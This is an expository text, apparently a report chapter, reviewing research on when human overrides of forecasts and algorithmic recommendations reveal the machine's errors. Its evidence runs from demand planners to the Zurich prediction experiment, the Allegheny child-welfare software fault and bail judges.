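Planners make many small changes even though these achieve little. Fildes and Goodwin suggest several motives, some supported by much better evidence than others.

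The researchers suggest that planners sometimes tweak a forecast to leave a "calling card", showing that they are still doing their job. Such a tweak would be a purely cosmetic override. But the researchers inferred this motive from the data, in which many changes were small and some were very small. Planners didn't admit to it, and no experiment isolated it.

A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early. Later, according to the consultant, everyone is tired and feels they have done enough to justify the meeting, so they approve the rest unchanged. Fildes and Goodwin present this as an anecdote, but a company could easily check it by recording the order in which it discusses its products. If the story is true, whether a forecast gets changed depends partly on its place on the agenda, and an analyst who didn't know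 the agenda would read both the early changes and the late approvals as judgements about the software.

Fildes and Goodwin borrow the theory of the illusion of control from psychology. When people put skill and effort into a task, they usually do have more control over the result, as with learning an instrument. Planners may carry this feeling of control over to sales, which they can't control, and believe they can predict random swings. The four-company data fit this idea but don't test it. Klusowski and colleagues rarely found inflated feelings of control in their experiments on choice, but adjusting a forecast takes more effort than a choice such as picking a lottery ticket.

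There is better evidence that people see patterns in noise. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people changed statistical forecasts without any extra information and made them worse. In one, by Lim and O'Connor, people kept making changes even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Fildes and Goodwin saw something similar in the review meetings, where managers could find a story for nearly every movement in a sales graph. For example, managers would say that sales had risen because customers stocked up before a price rise, and that customers hadn't done so the year before because interest rates had been high.

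A planner may also make a small change to hedge when she has some relevant information. Suppose she has heard that a rival might close a local shop. She expects to sell 800 units instead of 600 if it does, so she enters 650. That is a reasonable response to weak information, and it would explain why small changes got the direction right less often than large ones. A log would have to include the planner's reason for a change to distinguish a hedge from a cosmetic one.

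In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies studied did so effectively. Three of the four had software with a notes field, but their planners still couldn't use their notes to explain past changes to the researchers.

### The retailer that wasn't forecasting sales

At first, the retailer's planners seemed to be very bad at adjusting forecasts. When they raised forecasts, they doubled the average error, and 83% of those increases were either too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin wondered why a major national company would put so much effort into adjustments that made its forecasts worse.

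The planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely sales. If the software forecast sales of 500, a planner might enter 550 so that the shelves wouldn't run empty. The planner called this number a forecast, and the researchers scored it as one, but the planner may also have thought 500 was the most likely figure.

The planners were partly at fault. They had never defined what their numbers meant, so other managers could easily have mistaken 550 for expected sales. They also hadn't worked out how often the company could tolerate running out, or checked whether their margins led to overstocking. But it would be wrong to conclude from their changes that the software forecast too low. If a developer trained the next version on those changes, and the planners then added their usual margin, the company's stock would include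 the margin twice.

The retailer's decreases, by contrast, improved accuracy considerably. A planner who worries about empty shelves has a standing reason to raise forecasts and none to lower them, so when she lowers one, she is probably acting on new information. If that is right, an overseer can learn more from a change that goes against the person's usual incentive than from one that follows it.

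Clear instructions might not solve the problem. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) discusses earlier laboratory experiments in which forecasters took into account the service level, the company's target for how reliably it should have enough stock, even though they had clear instructions to give the most likely demand and a financial incentive to be accurate. In the paper's new experiment with 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, sales promotions made this worse. People were more prone to forecast too high during a promotion if the target was high.

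A planner who adds a margin may also be doing what the business needs. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a spare-parts chain. Letting merchants override the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with full automation. This is strong evidence for keeping the option to override, but it doesn't show whether the merchants predicted demand more accurately.

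### The choice of yardstick

Even when actual sales are known, people can disagree about whether an override helped, because the answer can depend on how they measure error. Percentage errors divide by actual sales, so the same miss counts for more when sales are low. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 units in two months. In the first month the company sells 700, and her change reduces the error from 100 units to 50. In the second it sells 500, and her change raises the error from 100 to 150. The two changes cancel out in units, but the percentage error falls by 7 points in the first month and rises by 10 in the second, so by that measure her changes appear to do harm.

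This particularly affects increases, because they reduce accuracy most when sales turn out low. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) uses a longer run of data from the household products company in the four-company study, where planners had changed 4,779 forecasts. With the most extreme values removed, the changes raised the average percentage error from 34.5% to 37.2%, but they lowered the median from 25.0% to 20.0%.

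Davydenko and Fildes propose a different measure. For each product, they divide the average size of the planner's errors by the average size of the software's, then combine these ratios with a geometric mean because it treats gains and losses evenly. If planners halve the error on one product and double it on another, the ordinary average of the two ratios is 1.25, which looks like a loss, while the geometric mean is 1. By this measure, the planners' changes reduced errors by 10% overall. Lowering forecasts reduced errors by 29%, while raising them reduced errors by only 4%.

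Upward changes therefore owe part of their bad reputation to how percentage errors are calculated, but not all of it. Increases also improved the forecast less often than decreases did (about 54% of the time, against 66%), and that comparison doesn't use percentage errors.

### Did planners know something the software didn't?

The four companies used old-fashioned software and didn't use it very well. For two of them, forecasting that sales would repeat the last period's figure did surprisingly well compared with the software. Some of the planners' gains may therefore have come from correcting poor forecasts. The case for human adjustment is stronger if planners contribute information the software lacks.

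In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same analysis to around 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. They found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk about the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change. Such an error may be pure chance, in which case it is a poor reason to distrust the next forecast.

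"Just over half" is an average over very different companies. Fahimnia and colleagues cite figures from an earlier version of the analysis in which the improvement in forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across datasets, apparently as a share of products. An organisation therefore can't assume that its own people are near the middle.

The reanalysis supports the earlier finding that decreases typically helped, while increases were more likely to do harm. Large decreases were particularly helpful, but the earlier finding on size now looks narrower, since size seems to be a good sign of information mainly when the planner is lowering the forecast. A companion article, *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), reports that smaller adjustments produced smaller changes in performance, a milder conclusion than the 2009 paper's statement that they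 often damaged accuracy.

With newer software, planners' large increases to forecasts can be unreliable. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines 30 million AI forecasts at a large European retailer, one for each product in each shop on each day. Large increases were more common than large decreases but often inaccurate, and on average planners' changes did not improve accuracy. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from the researchers' university, KLU, adds that planners changed roughly 5% of the forecasts and that only half of their changes helped.

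The planners often overcompensated for things like weather and discounts, which the AI had already taken into account. A planner who doubles the forecast because a big discount is coming might have been right with the four companies' simpler software, but here she counts the discount twice. She makes a large change confidently and bases it on a true fact, but the developer learns nothing new from it. A change adds information only if it reflects something the planner knows and the software hasn't already used, and planners may not be told which facts their software uses.

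When planners had information the system could not access, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70%. In a retail field experiment, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found that people added most to machine-learning forecasts over long periods with low uncertainty, and were least likely to help over short periods with high uncertainty. This fits the idea that people do badly when there is a lot of noise to explain.

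### Correcting the corrections

A biased change can still be useful if the bias is consistent. Fildes and colleagues estimated that the manufacturers should have kept about 45% of a planner's increase and 99% of a decrease, and that the retailer should have kept about 27% of an increase and 62% of a decrease. Their formula also lowers the software's forecast slightly. If a manufacturer's planner raised a forecast of 600 to 650, the formula would give about 615, and if she lowered it to 550, the formula would give about 548.

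On the held-back data, this correction cut the average error on the manufacturers' raised forecasts from 42.5% to 32.9%. The software's unadjusted forecasts had an average error of 32.3%, so by that measure the correction only undid the harm the planners had done. But the corrected forecasts had a lower median error than the software's, 18.9% against 21.0%, which suggests that the planners' increases contained some useful information, even though they were too optimistic. The correction helped more with the retailer's raised forecasts, cutting the average error from 47.7% to 27.4%, below the software's 30.3%.

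The 2025 reanalysis also found that a debiasing procedure improved adjusted forecasts. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) cites work by Brau and colleagues in which a machine detects and corrects the bias in people's adjustments. This method outperformed uncorrected adjustments in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field.

All these methods need the sales figures. Without them, nobody could have known to keep 45% of an increase and 99% of a decrease. A benefits office that wanted to correct its caseworkers' edits this way would first have to establish the right amount for a good sample of letters. Fildes and colleagues also warn that planners who know a formula will change their numbers may put in less effort, or may distort their adjustments in anticipation. If a planner learns that the company keeps only half of each increase, she can ask for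 twice the increase she wants.

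## Do reviewers step in where the machine is most wrong?

Demand planners sometimes have information that their software lacks, and the next month's sales show whether they were right to act on it. A reviewer of benefit letters or loan applications often has only the information the machine has, and may never learn the right answer. An overseer can still learn about the machine's errors from such a reviewer's overrides, but only if the reviewer overrides bad outputs more often than good ones.

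In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether reviewers step in where the machine is most wrong, using the maths-test task from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Their 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted the percentiles of 20 American high school students. Before each block of five, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected human recommendations within 2 percentiles of the model's and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could submit it or change it by any amount.

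Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its recommendations, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Being able to change them also raised participants' confidence in their own predictions from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale, but their average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Both groups started from nearly identical recommendations, so the difference in error comes from participants' changes.

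These reviewers changed 63% of the recommendations, by about 11 percentiles each time, although leaving them unchanged took less effort. As with the planners' forecasts, changes of that size can overshoot even when they go in the right direction.

Sele and Chugunova also compared how participants treated recommendations with large errors and the rest. They counted an error as large if the recommendation was among the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants had good reason to fix these, because a prediction that far off earned no bonus. Yet they changed 60% of the recommendations with large errors and 64% of the rest. When they did change one with a large error, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others.

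### How much can an overseer learn from one override?

In the made-up benefits office, the likelihood ratio of an override was 1.9, because the caseworker changed faulty letters 1.9 times as often as sound ones. If we count large errors as faults and everything else as sound, the ratio in this experiment is

0.60 / 0.64 ≈ 0.94.

To use the ratio, an overseer starts with the odds that an output is faulty before she knows whether anyone changed it. A quarter of the recommendations had large errors, so the odds were 1 to 3, or about 0.33. She multiplies these by the ratio, 0.94, and gets odds of 0.31, or a probability of about 24%. Learning that somebody overrode the recommendation lowers her estimate of a large error from 25% to 24%.

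Counting gives the same result. The 184 reviewers handled 3,680 recommendations, of which about 920 had large errors. They changed roughly 550 of those and 1,770 of the rest, so 24% of the changed recommendations had large errors, compared with 27% of the ones they left alone. An overseer with time to check only a few hundred cases would find about as many large errors by choosing cases at random as by choosing overridden ones.

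Sorting the overrides by size wouldn't help her either, since the Zurich participants tended to make larger changes to the better recommendations. Fildes and colleagues found the opposite for the manufacturers' planners, whose large changes were more reliable. The planners had heard about promotions and lost customers, whereas the Zurich participants had only the nine facts the model had already used.

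The made-up office's problem therefore also occurs in real data, where it is worse. People changed nearly two-thirds of the outputs, and a log of their changes would be almost useless for finding the bad outputs.

### Could anyone have seen the errors?

The gap between 60% and 64% is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone saw the same 20 students, so the large errors came from about five of them, and something peculiar about those five could have discouraged people from making changes. Sele and Chugunova found the same pattern when they used the exact size of each error instead of two categories, but that analysis still used only those 20 students. With a different 20, the ratio might well be slightly above 1, but a ratio of 3 would be much more surprising.

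That's because the participants had almost no way to spot a large error. A model makes one when a student does far better or worse than the nine facts suggest. If the facts point to the 50th percentile and the student scored at the 85th, a careful reviewer who reads the same facts will find a prediction of 50 reasonable and leave it. The experiment shows that reviewers without private information can override a model often without their overrides carrying any information about its errors. It doesn't show that reviewers are careless. Field studies have found that overrides were better targeted where reviewers did have extra information.

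Participants also changed recommendations less often when the recommended percentile was very high or very low, so the percentile itself had some influence on whether they stepped in, apart from whether it was wrong.

Nobody in Zurich learned how their predictions had turned out, but an earlier set of experiments suggests that such feedback wouldn't have improved matters. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had 1,156 online participants estimate the risk that criminal defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested before it, and 732 estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a computer-generated risk score in one of five formats: by itself, filled in as the default answer, with an explanation, with the true outcome revealed after each case,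 or only after they had given their own estimate.

Green and Chen measured how much the score influenced people's estimates. Suppose people who don't see the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and a participant who sees it answers 40%. She has moved halfway to the score, so its influence on her is 0.5. If people could tell good scores from bad ones, the influence would be greater where the score was more accurate. This happened in one of the ten combinations of task and format. In six there was no clear relationship, and in the other three, people relied on the score less when it was more accurate.

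Outcome feedback made the estimates worse. In the bail task, participants who received it did no better than people who never saw a risk score. On the first case, 43% of them gave the same answer as the score, but on later cases an average of only 26% did. Many apparently reacted to the yes-or-no outcomes by predicting risks near 0% or 100%. Someone monitoring the override rate would have seen it rise from 57% to 74% and might have suspected that the model was getting worse, even though it hadn't changed.

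Participants' ratings of the score were no more useful than their overrides. Green and Chen asked participants how accurate they thought the score was. People who had seen more accurate scores did not give higher ratings in any of the ten combinations, and they gave lower ratings in three.

These tests have the same weakness as the Zurich experiment. When a defendant's risk really is 30%, a score of 30% will look accurate if he turns up for trial and poor if he doesn't, and no reviewer can know in advance which will happen. But bad luck doesn't explain why overrides differed by race. In every format, participants on average went above the score for Black defendants and below it for white ones. Green and Chen had checked that the score was well calibrated, meaning that its risk estimates matched how often defendants broke the terms of release. An analyst who treated the overrides as corrections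 would have concluded that the score was too lenient towards Black defendants and too harsh towards white ones.

### When the error is in plain view

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) used AI errors that participants could see. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment of the third was wrong. For example, it gave a high probability of guilt when all seven witness statements suggested innocence.

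Half the participants saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other half judged first. In the case where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first got the verdict right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first, apparently because it anchored them.

Every participant also had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, as a reviewer would. The assessment was wrong, and 125 of the 150 participants changed it, an override rate of 83%. But only 58 of them reached the right verdict. The other 67 changed the AI's answer to "medium". They had noticed that something was wrong but only partly corrected it, like a caseworker who changes €600 to €650 when the right amount is €780. An overseer could reasonably treat the 125 overrides as a warning about the AI, but if a developer used them as correct answers for training, more than half would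 be wrong.

Judging first gave people limited protection from the AI's errors. Of the 74 who did so, 49 had the right verdict before they saw the AI's assessment, but only 32 gave the right one when they then confirmed or modified that assessment. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, left out the more ambiguous witness statements. The AI's assessment was wrong in three of the cases, and only about 30% of participants got all three right at the confirm-or-modify step, whichever order they had followed. Green and Chen had found that people who judged before seeing the score made the most accurate final estimates, but the scores in that study were mostly helpful, whereas these results concern wrong advice. Whether organisations should ask for a judgement first depends partly on what they want the record for.

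Reviewers may leave even a visible error in place if fixing it takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers who had to correct the wrong figures they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and workers who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

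If caseworkers behave similarly, the errors that take longest to fix will be underrepresented among their overrides. The caseworker can soften a greeting in seconds, but to correct the €600 she has to open the income file and redo the sum. The likelihood ratio then depends partly on how many clicks a correction takes, and it can differ between two offices that have the same model and equally capable staff.

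### Do professionals do better?

Most of these participants were students or online workers. Experiments that give professionals faulty AI output suggest that expertise helps, but that professionals still miss many of the errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with unaltered advice, they lowered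 scores on the other three by about twice this gap.

More experienced professionals may be better at resisting bad advice. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers, not a language model, had written the suggestions. The first ten were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. By contrast, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) found that accuracy held steady when some simulated AI drafts contained deliberate errors. This was a small pilot, and the paper calls for larger studies before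 anyone relies on the result.

All three studies measure how much harm bad advice does. They don't show how well an overseer could use the professionals' responses to find the bad advice, which also requires knowing how they respond to sound advice. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports responses to both. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw scores and reasons from a system built on Google's Gemini model, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI scores by at least 2 points to see whether reviewers would catch these seeded errors.

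The experts disagreed with 44% of the seeded errors and 10% of the correct scores. About 25% of the scores in this comparison were faulty, almost the same proportion as in the Zurich experiment, so we can compare the results. We calculated the last two columns below from the other columns and the error rate of about 25%.

| What reviewers did | On faulty outputs | On sound outputs | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault once we know they did it |
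|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the recommendation (Sele and Chugunova) | 60% | 64% | 0.94 | 24% |
| Disagreed with the AI's score (Dong and colleagues) | 44% | 10% | 4.4 | 59% |
| Revised their own score (Dong and colleagues) | 21% | 17% | 1.2 | 29% |

The experts objected far less often than the Zurich participants made changes, but their objections were much better evidence of a fault. They were also more likely to object when the error was larger, disagreeing with 29% of the scores that were 2 points off and 55% of those that were 4 points off. Even so, they let nearly half of the 4-point errors pass, which are large enough to turn the worst possible score into the best.

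Their revisions were much less informative than their stated disagreement. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. That may be too harsh, because the experts were revising their own scores, not the AI's. Someone who had given a video a 4 and then saw the AI give it a 1 could disagree with the AI and sensibly keep her 4. But the gap matters for anyone who designs a log. With the same experts and the same scores, an overseer could find many of the faults from the stated disagreement but hardly any from the revisions.

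The experts had several advantages over a typical reviewer. They had watched and scored every video before seeing the AI's opinion, and their instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong. The researchers had also discarded seeded errors that nobody could verify from the video. The experts could completely miss mistakes outside that selection. One biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct on their first viewing, while the AI flagged the error.

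Researchers can also make seeded errors harder. For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a team put 36 errors into an AI-written research paper, after removing those that were too obvious, and gave machine-learning researchers an hour to find what was wrong with it. A likelihood ratio from seeded errors therefore applies only to faults of similar difficulty. A benefits office that seeded its letters with misspelled names would probably measure a much higher ratio than one that seeded them with income from jobs that had ended.

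## When do overrides carry information the machine lacks?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave false risk scores to staff who were deciding whether children were in danger, something no researcher could ethically do on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether staff followed the wrong scores. Mostly they didn't, and this is the best field evidence that overrides can reveal a machine's errors.

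### A child-welfare tool with missing data

The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For each report, a call worker either "screens in" the case, which means sending someone to investigate, or closes it. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical tool that scores most cases from 1 to 20. It estimates the risk that officials will later remove a child from the home and the risk that someone will report the child again, and displays the higher score. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

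The tool calculates these scores from public records, such as a family's earlier welfare cases. The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the episode. In their 10,946 cases, the displayed score was too low 53% of the time and too high 24% of the time, though most of the errors were small.

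Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated all cases with the same score alike. The investigations suggest they were right to distinguish between them. More than half of the screened-in cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

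A decision to investigate was therefore about twice as likely when the score was too low, a likelihood ratio of about 2. In the Zurich forecasting experiment, the ratio was 0.94.

The missing flags are even stronger evidence. The fault left the flag off 1,958 of the 2,849 cases that should have had one, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in the unflagged cases about as often as the correctly flagged ones. This held even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

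### What the call workers could see

Besides the score, the workers had the report itself, which the tool didn't use, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they had practice reading the raw records.

The workers didn't need to notice that a score was wrong to screen in more of the families whose histories had gone missing. They could have ignored the score and read the file. Fogliato and colleagues think the workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they hadn't. They seem to have got many individual cases right without diagnosing the problem. An overseer could have diagnosed it from the log by asking why so many low-scoring cases were going to investigation and why the investigators kept finding something.

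The workers still paid some attention to the tool. They screened in 65% of the highest-risk cases before the county introduced it and 77% afterwards. Part of that increase came from cases that should have been flagged but weren't. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these cases still displayed fairly high scores, and that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

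The reanalysis also shows that the fault didn't affect families at random, so the affected families may have differed from the others in ways that even a correct score would have missed. Among cases with the same correct score, those displayed with too low a score had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in. Once screened in, they had about 2.8 times the odds of the investigation leading to services or a reopened case. These families do seem to have been at higher risk. The workers may have been responding partly to the missing records and partly to what they heard on the phone, and the data can't separate the two.

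The evidence is weaker for flags that the tool displayed by mistake. Workers closed 43% of the wrongly flagged cases and 34% of all flagged cases, for a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3. This ratio is modest and based on only 41 wrongly flagged cases. The reanalysis also found hints that workers screened in more of these cases than the risk justified, which would be automation bias.

### Most bail judges would do better to follow the algorithm

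Bail judges also have information that their algorithm doesn't use, but few of them benefit from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide which defendants to release before trial. The law lets these judges consider only the risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). Each judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and facts that the scores leave out, such as a detailed description of the charges and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer noted.

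A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it recommends, even if she agrees with it about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them (20%) commit misconduct. The algorithm could also release 80 people by choosing those with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of these (15%) would commit misconduct, the judge's overrides raise the misconduct rate by 5 percentage points.

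Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved after release. The city assigned judges to defendants more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The researchers measured how misconduct differed between stricter and more lenient judges, and extrapolated to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given risk score went free.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The review *Man and machine* (2026) gives the number of judges as 62, so this group is only about six people, too few to support more than tentative findings about what sets them apart.

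An overseer couldn't have identified the better judges by their override rates. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

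The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions, using only the data that the judges shared with the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed this second algorithm, so something outside the shared data must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than it did, which suggests that the other things they considered mostly added noise.

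Some of that noise came from the weaker judges giving too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, although that case was almost irrelevant to the defendant in front of them. In a survey about when they impose monetary bail, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones emphasised mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

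*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates. Training the next version on these overrides would teach it to detain more people, even though most of the overrides had made decisions worse.

### Merchants and new products

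Some reviewers may have useful information about only certain kinds of cases. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides lowered profits overall but raised them for products in the growth stage. This is probably because a new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which car models are becoming popular. For an old part with years of steady sales, the merchant probably knows little that isn't already in the data.

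This result seems to conflict with the other spare-parts experiment, in which merchants' overrides raised profits. The difference may come from what the merchants changed. In that experiment they changed a forecast that went into the algorithm, which still worked out how much to stock. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's, they changed the tool's decision. A merchant who knows something about demand doesn't necessarily know how much to order.

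If overrides help for new products and hurt for mature ones, a single override rate for the whole shop will hide the difference. An analyst would learn much more from the same log if they grouped the overrides by product age.

### Why people adjust when they know nothing extra

When people override an algorithm, they seem to form their own estimate and then settle on a point between it and the algorithm's, using about the same weight each time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. People could in principle change an output only when they know something the machine doesn't, but they don't seem to be that selective in practice.

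If the algorithm predicts *a*, the person would have predicted *h*, and she gives her own view a weight of *w*, then her final answer is

*a* + *w*(*h* − *a*).

A demand planner who gives equal weight to her own forecast and the software's can rely on the software too little one week and too much the next. In an ordinary week, the software forecasts 600 units and she would guess 650, so she enters 625, although she has no extra information to justify the change. The next week, the software again forecasts 600, but she learns of a promotion that should add 200 units. Her own guess rises to 850, and she enters 725 when she should have entered 800.

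She overrides the software in both weeks, so an overseer learns nothing from the fact that she made a change. The overseer can still learn from the size of the change, because 125 units is much more than 25. A constant weight only shrinks every change she would have made by the same proportion. The log is less informative mainly because of the 50 units of noise in her own estimate, which the averaging passes into it.

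How bad this is depends on how the noise compares with the private information. If the two are unrelated, the share of the variation in her changes that reflects private information is

σ<sub>p</sub>² / (σ<sub>p</sub>² + σ<sub>n</sub>²),

where σ<sub>p</sub> is the standard deviation of the effect of her private information and σ<sub>n</sub> is that of her noise. Suppose she has private information in one week out of ten, and that it is equally likely to call for 200 units more or 200 fewer. Then σ<sub>p</sub>² is 4,000. If her noise has a standard deviation of 50 units, about 62% of the variation in her changes is informative. If it is 100 units, the share falls to 29%. The weight *w* cancels out, so persuading her to defer more to the software would make her changes smaller without making them any more informative.

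Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this behaviour in an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average in this way, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which factors the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. That fits the case of the European retailer whose planners adjusted for discounts that the AI had already taken into account. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards changing the forecast only for what they privately knew, which reduced error by 34%.

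*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. People also contribute less when the AI already has their information, as happened with the European retailer's discounts.

### Asking only for the missing piece

Systems that use a person's judgement as an input to an algorithm usually ask for a whole forecast. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking instead how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use.

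If the system asks only about the promotion, the planner who hears of it would answer "plus 200" instead of "850". Her whole forecast combines the promotion's effect with her reading of past sales, including her random error in that reading. The algorithm can analyze past sales well without her, so the narrower question avoids collecting that error.

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that this narrower question leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. If people were perfectly consistent, both questions would work equally well, because the algorithm could work out how people use the shared data and subtract its effect. The advantage grows as people become more erratic with the shared data, and shrinks as they become more erratic with their private information, since the answers to both questions contain that second kind of error. Experiments with students and online workers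 supported these predictions.

The narrower question also makes it clearer why an output is unchanged. A planner who answers "zero" is saying she knows nothing relevant beyond what the software uses, whereas one who leaves a forecast alone may not have looked at it.

Asking only for information the tool didn't use would have worked badly in Allegheny County, however, because the tool was supposed to use each family's history. Call workers would have had no reason to mention earlier welfare cases, which the fault had erased. This narrower question suits a machine that works as designed but lacks some relevant information. To find out whether the machine is malfunctioning, an overseer also needs people's judgement about facts it should already have.

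### How advice can erase what people knew

So far, the planner has kept her own estimate and blended it with the machine's. People may instead drop their own view altogether once they see advice from a system that is usually right.

Suppose an AI labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. A person working alone labels 70 correctly, including 10 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. If she sees the AI's labels and adopts all of them, her score rises from 70 to 80, but her correct labels for those 10 photographs disappear from the record. A perfect rule for choosing between her original labels and the AI's would have produced 90 correct labels, but no rule can produce more than 80 once the two sets are identical.

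In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener and colleagues (2021) found that people with AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers grew more alike. They describe this as a loss of "unique human knowledge". In simulations, it also weakened the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined answer to be better than most of its members' answers. That tendency depends on people making different mistakes.

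Accuracy alone can't show whether a reviewer is still contributing anything. Her results may keep improving while her overrides become rarer and less informative, and her manager has no reason to worry until the AI starts making a new kind of mistake.

### Which conditions make an override informative?

Private information seems close to necessary. Overrides were useless for finding errors among the Zurich participants, who had none, and useful among the call workers, who had plenty. But private information clearly isn't sufficient, because the weaker bail judges read the same reports as the better ones and made worse decisions than the algorithm. The information must also concern the error in question. A call worker who hears that a child is injured can correct a low score, but a planner who hears about a discount may only be repeating information the software already has.

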